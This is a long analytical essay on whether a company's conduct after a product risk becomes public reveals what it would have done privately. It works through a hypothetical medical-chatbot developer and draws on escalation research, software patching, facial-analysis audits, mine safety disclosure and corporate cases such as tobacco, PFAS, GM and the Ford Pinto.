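The critic assumes that Orrin faced much the same choice after the finding as it would have faced at the release. Research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing course of action, challenges that assumption.

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students role-play an investment decision. A company with falling income had extra money to spend on developing either its consumer or its industrial products. Some students chose between them, while others learned that someone else had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, which showed the chosen products doing either well or badly, before dividing another $20 million between the two. Students put far more money into failing products if they had made the original choice themselves.

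The products' prospects were the same whoever had picked them. If responsibility alone makes people stick with a decision, a founder who approved the chatbot may defend it against evidence that would have stopped them from approving it. The founder may want to avoid admitting a mistake, or may find it easier to doubt the university team than to accept having endangered patients, and neither motive would have existed before the release.

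This would make persistence weaker evidence of indifference, but not worthless. In the earlier example of strong pressure, persistence raised an observer's confidence in indifference from 50% to 80%. Suppose that attachment to its own decision raises either kind of developer's probability of persisting by 0.2, to 0.6 for an indifferent developer and 0.3 for a cautious one. Persistence should then raise the observer's confidence only to 67%. That figure would be lower if cautious founders were more prone to self-justification than indifferent ones, which is possible, since someone who cares about patients has more to regret.

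The evidence that responsibility has this effect is weaker than its fame suggests. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated the exercise with 365 Polish-speaking participants and reported the results in Economics and Business Review (2021). Their sample was about 50% larger than Staw's, and they found no sign of escalation. People put more money into whichever products had done well, regardless of who had made the first decision. The replication left out one step, in which Staw asked the students who had made the first decision to justify it briefly. The researchers had reasons for the change, but it may matter for companies, which often explain publicly why a new product is safe and then have that explanation to defend.

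Earlier attempts, as Białek and colleagues describe them, also had mixed results. One found escalation in simulated managerial decisions, another found none in marketing decisions, and a third found it among German participants but not among Chinese ones. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. Some people probably escalate in some circumstances, but neither Orrin's critics nor its defenders can assume that its founder did.

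Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the effect when it appears. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, point out that people who choose an option usually prefer it, while a group that inherits the option includes some who would have chosen the other one. In their two experiments, people who inherited the option and preferred it reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it. After accounting for preferences, they found no further effect of responsibility.

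This helps the critic less than it seems to. Persistence would then reveal that Orrin's founder preferred the product from the start, but the founder formed that preference without knowing about the wrong doses. Someone who has liked a product for a year may read bad news about it more charitably than someone deciding for the first time whether to sell it. The founder could have kept the chatbot after the finding because they had preferred it to every alternative, and still have rejected it if the original description had included the wrong doses.

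### Persisting without making a mistake

Persistence that looks like escalation is sometimes sensible. Suppose the chatbot cost 9 to build, costs 1 more to keep running, and will bring in 12. Orrin counts the expected harm to patients as 5 in the same units, and can only keep the chatbot or withdraw it.

| Orrin's decision | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build and release, not knowing of the risk | 12 − 9 − 1 = 2 | Goes ahead |
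| Build and release, knowing of the risk | 12 − 9 − 1 − 5 = −3 | Declines |
| Keep the finished chatbot, knowing of the risk | 12 − 1 − 5 = 6 | Continues |

Orrin gives the harm the same weight throughout and makes no error. It continues because it has already spent the 9 and cannot get it back, so that money is no longer a cost of continuing. The critic would wrongly conclude that Orrin would have gone ahead had it known of the harm. Keeping a finished product costs less than building it did, even without new contracts or customers, which are the usual sources of lock-in.

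The critic's inference can still hold here. If the harm had a weight of only 1, Orrin would have gone ahead in all three rows. The money already spent also cannot explain a failure to take an easy step, such as emailing the clinics.

### From role-play to companies

Escalation experiments usually concern projects that lose money. Continuing to invest in a failing product line looks like a mistake because it hurts the decision-maker's own employer. Orrin's chatbot is selling well, and the harm falls on patients. Sticking with it could be profitable, so there is less need for a psychological explanation. Staw's students also had no jobs or money at risk, and they answered without lawyers, colleagues or a board.

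Researchers have begun to test more experienced people. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments on new product development with innovation managers. They found that past mistakes of persisting with a failing project affected later escalation differently from past mistakes of dropping a promising one too early. A company's history may therefore affect how long it persists with a product, separately from how much it cares about the people the product might hurt.

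Publicity adds accountability, but the experimental evidence on accountability is also weak. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed attempt in 2021 to reproduce earlier findings about how holding people accountable affects escalation. The team closely followed the original materials, then tried again with a stronger form of accountability. These experiments are little help in predicting whether press coverage will make a founder more or less stubborn.

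A change of managers offers a rough test outside the laboratory. If Orrin's founder leaves and a successor who had no part in the release promptly fixes the chatbot, the founder's attachment to the original decision becomes a more plausible explanation for the delay, though the successor may simply care more about patients. If the successor doesn't fix it either, self-justification is a less likely explanation, and the rules, contracts and bonuses they both worked under deserve more attention. The test is limited because a successor may come to like an inherited product. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a 2022 study of whether changing who is responsible reduces escalation, and records its outcome as mixed.

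## Studies comparing companies' conduct before and after disclosure

Several groups of researchers have compared companies' conduct before and after a risk became public. Unlike role-play, these comparisons can show how a real company reacts when newspapers report a fault in its product. They are most useful when the company already knew of the risk, because then only the publicity is new. If publicity by itself changes what companies do, their conduct afterwards is a poor guide to what they would have done about a risk only they knew of.

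A prompt fix after a fault becomes public is a less reliable guide to what a company would have done in private than a failure to fix it. Suppose 100 companies learn privately of a fault and 50 fix it within a year, but 80 would have fixed it if newspapers had reported it. If publicity never makes a company less willing to act, the 20 that would not fix a public fault would not fix a private one either. But 30 of the 80 that would fix a public fault would not have fixed it in private.

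### Software flaws

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program can publish it or report it privately. Private reports often go through CERT/CC, a coordination centre that passes them to the program's maker (the vendor) and publishes the details later. Vendors therefore know of many flaws before the public does.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to measure how quickly vendors release patches for security flaws. They found that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw and disclosure raised that to 2.5%, the median wait would fall from about 69 days to about 27. An earlier version of the study,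 *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that disclosing a flaw immediately brings the patch forward by almost 29 days.

So vendors that know of a flaw fix it sooner when the public knows too, and someone who saw only their response to published flaws would overestimate how fast they fix secret ones. But vendors did not ignore private reports. They patched severe flaws faster than mild ones, and they were slower with flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and gave them useful analysis. The quality of a private warning may therefore matter, as well as whether the company received one. An email to Orrin's support desk would probably achieve less than a full report from an organization its engineers trust.

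Publishing a software flaw also makes it more dangerous, because attackers can read about it. In the Alder and Birch example's terms, *p* rises along with the cost of bad publicity. A vendor that cares about its users then has a reason to hurry, so the faster patches do not prove that vendors were indifferent while the flaw was secret. Orrin's case is different because newspaper reports do not make its chatbot more likely to agree with a wrong dose, and they may make patients more cautious. If Orrin knew about the wrong doses for months and fixed them only after the reports, concern for patients would be a poor explanation of the timing.

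Other kinds of outside pressure seem to have a similar effect. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that vendors patch faster under legislative pressure.

In The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), the software researcher Derek Jones re-examined data covering 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had made available. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than flaws that only the vendor had heard about. Jones suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that vendors fix those first. Severity would then be a confounder, something that affects both how a flaw comes to light and how soon the vendor fixes it.

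Invented figures show how a confounder can hide the effect of publicity:

| | Reported privately | Made public |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flaws | 80 flaws, patched after 40 days | 20 flaws, patched after 30 days |
| Mild flaws | 20 flaws, patched after 100 days | 80 flaws, patched after 80 days |
| Average for all flaws | 52 days | 70 days |

Publicity leads companies to patch both mild and serious flaws faster. Public flaws still take 18 days longer to patch on average than non-public ones, because most of them are mild and companies patch mild flaws more slowly.

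Jones then used a Cox model, a standard statistical method for waiting times that can handle flaws still unpatched when a study ends. He reports that the result reversed after he adjusted for severity, year and type of vendor, with private flaws taking 35% longer to patch than public ones. His printed figures do not seem to support this. A positive coefficient in a Cox model means a shorter wait, because the model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, but Jones appears to have read it as a longer one. On the standard reading, his coefficients imply that vendors patched a private flaw of average severity faster than a public one in 2001 and 2002, and more slowly only in 2003. Jones himself calls the model's quality very poor. His account of the confounder is still plausible, but the evidence that publicity speeds up patches comes from Arora and colleagues, not his reanalysis.

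The same confounder could mislead a critic of AI developers. If researchers report the most dangerous faults privately while newspapers mostly cover strange but harmless chatbot replies, a developer that fixes the worst faults first will seem to ignore publicity.

### Facial analysis software

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies faces as male or female. They used pictures of 1,270 politicians from African and Nordic countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

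Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 to find out whether naming the companies had made a difference (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.50%. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates.

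| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

The comparison is limited because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. They may have improved a great deal from a worse start, or not at all. Raji and Buolamwini also had particular reasons for choosing them, since police were using Amazon's software and the head of Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos therefore knew that software like its own tended to fail darker-skinned women. Its product still did so months later, though the company may not have had time to retrain it.

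It is less clear from the study whether the three named companies were responding to publicity or to information. The auditors sent them the results in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported them. IBM replied that it had been working on a more accurate version for nine months, and Microsoft replied that it had already taken steps to improve, according to Quartz. Megvii didn't reply. IBM's new version was ready by the time Buolamwini presented the audit at a conference in February 2018, so it can hardly have been a response to press coverage alone. Microsoft and Megvii released theirs about four months later. But all three knew from the start that the results would come out, so even during those seven weeks they were not in the position of a company that alone knows of a fault and expects to keep it quiet.

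IBM's claims also show why outsiders should measure a fix themselves. The company told the auditors that its new software misclassified about 3.5% of darker-skinned women, but the follow-up test found an error rate of about 17%. IBM had counted only the cases where the software was at least 99% confident of its answer.

A later test partly supplies the missing evidence about Amazon. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. Amazon had lagged before any published audit named it, but nine months after one did, its gap in classifying gender was only 0.5 points. Microsoft's gap was 0.25 points. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had tested, had a gap of 19.1 points. Amazon's two results come from different sets of photographs, so they are not strictly comparable, but Clarifai's result suggests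 that the celebrity photographs were not easy for all software.

However, when the same programs estimated people's ages, Microsoft's and Amazon's had gaps of about 29 points and again performed worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues conclude that audits may lead companies to improve only on the tasks that the audits publicly test.

If they are right, a fix after publicity is weak evidence of what the company would have done on its own. A more innocent explanation is that age is harder to estimate. Even Microsoft's program, the best of the three at the task, came within eight years of the correct age only 74% of the time. Or perhaps nobody at either company had measured the gap, though both had just learned that their software failed darker-skinned women at one task, which was an obvious reason to check the others. If Orrin corrected its advice on the six medicines in the university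 study and tested no others, a critic could fairly suspect that it was responding to the newspapers.

### Mine safety records that were already public

The study of American mines separates the effect of publicity from the effect of knowledge better than the audits do, because the new rules only made already public records more prominent.

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller responded by adding mine safety to the financial reform bill then before Congress, arguing that companies did not have to disclose their safety records to the public. The federal inspectorate, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, had posted inspections, violations and injuries for every mine on its website since 2000. But few people visited the site, and Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Real Effects of Mandatory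 Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, the working-paper version of the study, that the records were hard to use. The website often listed a mine under a subsidiary. For example, a reader would have had to trace a mine owned by Pacific Corp. through an energy company to find that it belonged to Berkshire Hathaway.

The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) requires mine owners to list specified violations, penalties, legal actions and deaths in their regular financial reports. They must also file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger. The inspectorate usually posts its findings online within 24 hours, before the notice reaches investors.

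Christensen and colleagues used data from 2002 to 2013 to compare about 2,700 mines whose owners report to the SEC with about 23,500 whose owners do not. They subtracted the change in citations and injuries at the second group from the change at the first, which removes the influence of anything that affected all mines equally, such as better equipment. The remaining difference was a fall of 11% in citations and 13% in injuries.

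The disaster itself might have frightened large listed companies more than other owners, which would produce the same pattern even if the reports had no effect. The researchers checked for this and found that the groups had followed similar trends before 2010. The groups had also responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that covered every mine and, like the reports, came after deadly accidents in West Virginia.

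Injuries fell along with citations, which suggests that the mines became safer. Citations could also have fallen because inspectors went easier on mines once they knew that investors would see the results, much as restaurant inspectors have given more scores just above the cut-off for a better grade when customers can see the grades. But if mine inspectors had relabelled serious violations as minor ones, which owners do not have to report, minor citations should have risen, and they did not.

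A company's shares fell by 0.41% on average after it reported an imminent danger, and mutual funds with stated social aims cut their holdings the most. In coal mines, where the researchers could measure output, the lower productivity raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue, which is a rough estimate of what the owners had been unwilling to pay for safety. The owners knew much the same facts before 2010 and could have paid for the same improvements then, but on average they did so only when investors were watching. An observer who inferred their earlier intentions from their conduct after 2010 would therefore have judged them too favourably.

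This conclusion is weaker because senior managers have to certify financial reports, so the law made them sign off on safety records every quarter. A chief executive may have noticed for the first time what a mine manager had known for years. Publicity can thus inform a company's senior managers as well as the public. Similarly, a critic of Orrin who finds that an engineer knew of the wrong doses has not yet shown that anyone with the power to stop the release knew of them. The figures are also averages, which could reflect small improvements by most owners or large ones by a few.

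### What AI companies tell investors after an incident

Mine owners have to report serious safety violations whether or not investors would consider them important. AI companies have no such duty, and their filings are a much weaker record of what they do. For each of 1,901 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk to investors before the incident and whether it did so afterwards.

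| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already covered the relevant type of risk in its filings when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. That same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in any filing before or after the incident.

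Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, or about 1%, led a company to revise its disclosures to mention the product, technology or harm involved. In July 2022, for example, Tesla revised its disclosures after a fatal crash to mention its Full Self-Driving feature by name. Where companies had already disclosed the type of risk, they left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made only general edits in another 44%.

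Filings describe risks to investors, so these figures do not prove that AI companies are indifferent to the harm they cause. American law requires companies to disclose a risk if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. A company may therefore have no duty to mention a harm that worries it greatly but will never affect its profits, and it may describe another harm in detail only because the victims are likely to sue. Companies stopped disclosing seven risks, four of them after settling lawsuits.

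Company size also matters. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in such large companies. If Orrin were a small listed company, the wrong doses could threaten its survival and would belong in its filings, but the same fault under the same managers might not be mentioned if Orrin were a minor division of Amazon.

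A company can also change its product without changing its filings. Cruise, a self-driving car company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and the social media company Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute changes like these to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

Filings can be more useful as evidence of what a company knew. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, so it could hardly claim that it had never considered accidents involving driver assistance. Even this evidence is weak, because almost half of the valid matches rely on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Such sentences can become routine. Earlier research on cybersecurity found that companies' warnings were associated with later breaches, but less so after the SEC issued guidance in 2011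 and companies began to include warnings regardless of their exposure.

The share of AI incidents whose type of risk never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Disclosure rose for many types of risk at once after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which suggests that companies were responding to a common event more than to their own failures. The study does not cover private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

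### Why organisations abandon contested algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 cases in which people had called on an organisation to give up an algorithm because of its harms. The algorithms included hiring software, chatbots and predictive policing. The organisations had abandoned 24 of them and were still using the rest.

Johnson and colleagues chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documentation to reconstruct what happened, and they stopped adding cases when new ones raised no new themes, so their numbers do not show that 60% of such campaigns succeed. The study is more useful for its account of why some campaigns succeeded and others did not. The outcome depended partly on whether the public knew about the algorithm and could examine it, how visible the criticism was, how the organisation had built the algorithm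 into its work, what regulation applied, and who the developer marketed it to. Most of these are facts about an organisation's situation, and a critic could know all of them without learning what anyone there wanted.

An organization's final decision can reveal little about its intentions, as a case from Arkansas shows. The state introduced an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid would receive, and many of them lost hours they relied on. One asked the state to return to assessments by people. Nobody there could explain why the algorithm had cut that person's hours, and officials resisted efforts to abandon it. The state gave it up three years later, after a court had ruled it invalid. Someone who knew only that Arkansas had dropped a harmful algorithm might think officials did so because they cared about the people affected. The three years of resistance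 are better evidence of how much they cared, because during that time they knew of the complaints and no court had yet forced them to act.

Some organisations acted much faster, within days or even hours of the harm becoming known. Speed alone is hard to interpret, because switching off a chatbot takes far less effort than replacing the system that allocates a state's home care.

PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will occur, may offer the most telling comparison in the collection. Dozens of American police departments used it, and only some abandoned it. They had all bought the same product and could read the same criticism, so neither the algorithm's faults nor public knowledge of them can fully explain why some departments dropped it and others kept it. The departments may have differed in how much they cared about the harm, but also in their budgets, their contracts or the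 strength of local opposition.

Public sources rarely show why an organisation acted as it did. Johnson and colleagues relied on news reports, court documents and public records. They suspect that organisations also had reasons they did not announce, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial forecasts, and suggest that researchers speak to the people who made the decisions.

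## Companies whose internal records show what they intended

Lawsuits and official inquiries sometimes uncover documents that a company's staff wrote before the public knew of a risk. An observer can then compare what the company's later conduct suggested with what its managers knew at the time. For American cigarette makers and the makers of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, persistence after the risk became public was a good guide to what they had been willing to do in private. The records on General Motors' ignition switch and the Ford Pinto are harder to interpret, and people still argue about both.

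### Cigarette makers after 1953

Doctors had evidence against smoking before the industry organised a response. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces this evidence to a 1939 paper by two surgeons and a landmark article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1950. In late 1953 the press reported that cigarette tar had caused tumours in mice. The largest companies replied in January 1954 with a newspaper advertisement, the "Frank Statement", which denied that cigarettes were harmful and promised to support research.

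The US Surgeon General called excessive smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1957 and repeated the warning in a medical journal in 1959. According to *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes*, tobacco companies kept marketing cigarettes and refined their marketing with filtered cigarettes, low-tar cigarettes and coupons. An observer in 1960 might have concluded that the companies would have sold cigarettes even if they had known of the danger from the start, but could also have supposed that they sincerely doubted the evidence, as many doctors still did.

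Internal documents make it much less plausible that the companies sincerely doubted the risks. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, another large manufacturer, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it.

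The purpose of the companies' joint research committee is better evidence about the chief executives than Teague's survey, which does not prove that any of them agreed with it. John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, persuaded them that paying for science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could use it to create doubt. They set out to keep smokers unsure whether cigarettes caused cancer, whereas executives who were unsure themselves would have had reason to find out.

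None of this shows what the same companies would have done in 1920, when they had no such evidence. The closest evidence is the brands they launched after 1953. A company has spent little on a brand before launching it, so past spending on the brand cannot explain the decision to launch it. But lock-in still matters, because a company that sold little except tobacco had a lot to lose by admitting the danger.

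### The makers of PFAS

DuPont made Teflon using C8, or PFOA, a PFAS chemical it bought from 3M. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares 39 internal documents from the two companies, dated 1961 to 2006, with published research.

In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers even at low doses, and recommended handling them "with extreme care". A 1970 memo described C8 as highly toxic when inhaled. In 1979 DuPont's laboratory gave two dogs a single dose of a related salt, and both died within two days. DuPont and 3M then surveyed workers about their pregnancies. Two of eight babies born to DuPont workers had eye defects, and 3M had seen eye defects in the offspring of exposed rats.

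DuPont took the danger seriously enough to move women out of jobs that exposed them to C8, though two cases of birth defects among eight births prove little by themselves. It presented the move to staff as a precaution. In a 1981 briefing, it told employees there was no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects at the company. Ten years later, it wrote in a draft press release about contaminated groundwater that C8 had no known ill effects in people at the levels found.

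Outsiders began to learn of this through a lawsuit that a West Virginia landowner brought in 1998. From 2011 a scientific panel, which DuPont funded under the settlement of a later case, linked PFOA to kidney and testicular cancer, among other diseases. DuPont resisted in the meantime, and in 2006 one of its vice-presidents wrote an urgent email seeking a statement from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Teflon products were safe and that PFOA had no known effects on human health. American manufacturers did not finish eliminating PFOA until the end of 2015.

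DuPont's internal documents show that it knew of serious warning signs about C8 and kept using it for decades. Without them, an observer in 2006 might have inferred that DuPont would have kept using C8 had it known of the danger earlier. With them, we don't have to infer what it would have done in those years.

3M's decision to stop making Scotchgard, its PFAS fabric treatment, would have given too favorable an impression of its earlier attitude. When 3M announced the decision in 2000, a DuPont lawyer's email said the reasons were that the chemical persisted in the environment and was present in people's blood. But 3M researchers had already found PFAS in fish in the 1970s, as *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* notes, and the company had shared toxicity results with DuPont.

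The secrecy about PFAS was less complete than Gaber and colleagues suggest when they say that industry knew the chemicals were toxic forty years before the public health community did. In 1980, 3M's medical director published an article reporting that the company's workers had raised levels of these chemicals in their blood, though it reported no ill effects. During the 1980s, other researchers published evidence of liver damage in animals.

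The evidence that the companies knew of a risk also varied in strength. DuPont's own doctor found that raised liver enzymes were nearly four times as common among workers near Teflon as among others. The company had two laboratories retest the samples, adopted the more permissive definition of normal and decided that it had no conclusive evidence of a problem. That could have been an honest reading of a small study. A 1994 memo on C8, which recommended looking for less toxic replacements, is harder to excuse because the people who wrote it also wanted it destroyed.

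Much of the evidence on smoking was already in medical journals, so the cigarette makers mainly hid what they thought of it, whereas the PFAS makers mostly withheld the evidence itself. The PFAS makers also tried to influence public research, and *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* describes internal documents about a plan to "command the science".

### The General Motors ignition switch

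From 2002, General Motors (GM) sold small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock the key out of position, which cut the engine, power steering and power brakes and disabled the airbags. GM recalled about 700,000 cars in February 2014 and more than two million by March. It has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept airbags from opening.

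The chairman of the House Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee said at its 2014 *GM Ignition Switch Recall* hearing that GM had considered fixes twice in 2004 and 2005 and had rejected them because tooling and parts cost too much. One rejected change, to the head of the key, would have cost less than a dollar a car. From this public record, an observer would naturally have inferred that GM knew people might die and decided that saving them was too expensive.

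GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. Valukas told the Senate that the engineers who studied the problem in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that the airbags would fail (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). They knew that the cars stalled but thought drivers could still steer to the roadside, so they treated the switch problem as an inconvenience and argued about whether a fix was worth the money.

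GM was fairly open about the stalling at first. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a February 2005 notice that warned dealers, but not customers, of a possible "stall" and suggested removing unnecessary items from key chains. When reporters asked about the problem that June, GM acknowledged it but denied that it was a safety issue.

The information needed to explain the failures was spread across the company. Some employees had understood by 2001 that a loss of electrical power would disable the airbags. In 2007 a Wisconsin police officer connected a fatal crash with the switch. GM had an electronic copy of his report that year, but according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), no engineer investigating the switch reported seeing it until 2014. The engineer who had approved the weak switch had ordered a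 stronger one for new cars in 2006 without changing the part number, so investigators spent years wondering why newer cars had fewer airbag failures when they seemed to have the same switch.

GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told employees that Valukas had found no conspiracy and no employee who traded safety against cost, according to Fortune's *GM fires 15 workers following internal recall probe* (2014). The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) called the investigation "little more than an elaborate whitewash" and complained that it had not examined why GM chose the weak switch in 2001 when a stronger design existed.

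In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) added that GM's senior managers had approved a safety recall of other models in May 2004 for stalling alone. GM had also lost a court case in the 1970s over whether a fault that stopped cars on the road was a safety defect. This is a strong objection to the claim that nobody at GM could have seen stalling as dangerous. But GM agreed to the 2004 recall only after a long investigation by the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and NHTSA itself accepted that some stalls were not safety issues. The objection also doesn't refute Valukas's main point, because someone could know that a stalled car is dangerous without knowing that its airbags will not open.

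Valukas also had a client to consider, since he and his firm represented GM when it settled a criminal investigation the following year. His account can be checked against the detailed statement of facts that GM had to admit in the settlement, which is included in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The statement supports his account of what the engineers misunderstood in 2004 and 2005, but it also describes deliberate concealment, then and later.

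In 2005 a GM manager kept the word "stall" out of a new bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. By the spring of 2012 several GM staff knew that the faulty ignition switch could disable airbags, but GM didn't tell NHTSA or the public for about 20 months. During that time GM staff gave NHTSA presentations on how promptly the company handled recalls, and dealers sold used cars with the faulty switch under a GM certificate that covered the ignition and keys. A 23-year-old man died in one of the affected models in Quebec in June 2013. GM forfeited $900 million, and Michigan Public (2015) quoted the US transportation secretary as saying that GM had "actively concealed the truth".

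The evidence is mixed on whether GM would have fixed the switch in 2005 if its engineers had understood how it affected the airbags. One manager working on the Cobalt, the best known of the affected cars, thought that losing power steering and brakes was a safety problem, and argued for a fix regardless of cost. This suggests that the debate would have gone differently if everyone had seen the switch as dangerous. The events of 2012 are evidence against this, because GM's investigators kept the fault out of the recall process when they knew it could kill, although they had promptly taken it to the first stage of that process in 2005, when they thought it was minor.

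Some of the same people were involved both times, including the manager who had removed the word "stall". But by 2012, admitting the fault meant answering for years of deaths and lawsuits, which it would not have meant in 2005. The concealment is therefore strong evidence of what GM would do about a danger it had already let grow, but weaker evidence of what its engineers would have done at the beginning.

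### The Ford Pinto

Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of waiting eight years to make its Pinto safer in rear-end collisions because an internal analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, had shown that earlier changes would not pay. Mother Jones (1977) also printed the calculation, from a Ford memo on deaths from fuel leaks and fires:

| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
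| Benefit of a fix | 180 deaths at $200,000, 180 serious burns at $67,000 and 2,100 vehicles at $700 | $49.5 million |
| Cost of a fix | 12.5 million vehicles at $11 | $137 million |

Many readers concluded that Ford's managers had made this calculation when they designed the Pinto and had decided to let its passengers burn. Ford recalled the car in 1978.

Ford staff wrote the memo in 1973, when the Pinto had been on sale for about three years, to argue against a stricter rule that NHTSA was proposing. It dealt with fires after rollovers, covered vehicles from every manufacturer and took its value for a life from NHTSA's figures. In a 1991 article in the *Rutgers Law Review*, the legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued that the public had misunderstood the memo. WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto* describes how a Ford manager used Schwartz's article to rebut a journalist's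 joke about exploding Pintos.

The table Mother Jones printed supports part of this. Its heading refers to a rollover test, and it counts 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, although the magazine reported just over two million Pintos on the road. The memo therefore cannot show how Ford decided where to put the Pinto's fuel tank. It is not evidence of concealment either, since Ford wrote it for the regulator.

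But the case against Ford does not depend on the memo. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, Tamura (1981) upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for Richard Grimshaw, who was 13 when the Pinto he was in caught fire. In Ford's crash tests, a Pinto's fuel tank had ruptured at 21 miles an hour. Engineers could have strengthened the car with parts costing between $1.80 and about $10 each. Executives knew the test results when they approved production. At a meeting in April 1971, they discussed a report that recommended delaying some protective parts until 1976 to save $10.9 million. Ford built Grimshaw's car six months after that meeting. Tamura concluded that Ford had shown "callous indifference to public safety".

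That judgment has weaknesses as evidence. An appeals court has to view the facts in the light most favourable to the side that won at trial. The main witness on what managers had intended was Harley Copp, a former executive whose employment Ford had ended. The April 1971 report covered many models besides the Pinto and said that further tests might show the extra parts to be unnecessary. But the report did not depend on Copp's memory, and his successor confirmed that the test results had gone up the chain of command. Critics may have been right about Ford even though the famous memo they relied on was the wrong document to cite.

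### Knowledge and concealment

The four companies or industries differed most in what their decision-makers knew and what they did to stop others from finding out.

| Case | What the decision-makers knew before the public did | What they hid |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers from 1953 | Company scientists accepted much of the evidence, and executives probably knew this | Their own view of the evidence |
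| DuPont from the 1970s | C8 was toxic to animals and might harm workers | Unfavourable studies and the workers' birth defects |
| GM in 2004 and 2005 | Cars stalled, but not that airbags would fail | The word "stall" in a bulletin |
| GM from 2012 to 2014 | The switch could disable airbags | The safety defect |
| Ford in 1970 and 1971 | The fuel tank failed crash tests at low speed, according to the court | No active deception in the evidence that the court described |

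Hiding a risk before it becomes public is usually stronger evidence of indifference than continuing as before once it is public. A company that hides a danger knows about it privately, which is the situation the critic's claim is about. Most innocent explanations for continuing do not explain hiding the risk. A contract might stop Orrin from changing its chatbot, but it would not require Orrin to tell clinics that the chatbot was safe. A manager who thinks a finding is wrong has less reason to hide it than one who thinks it is right.

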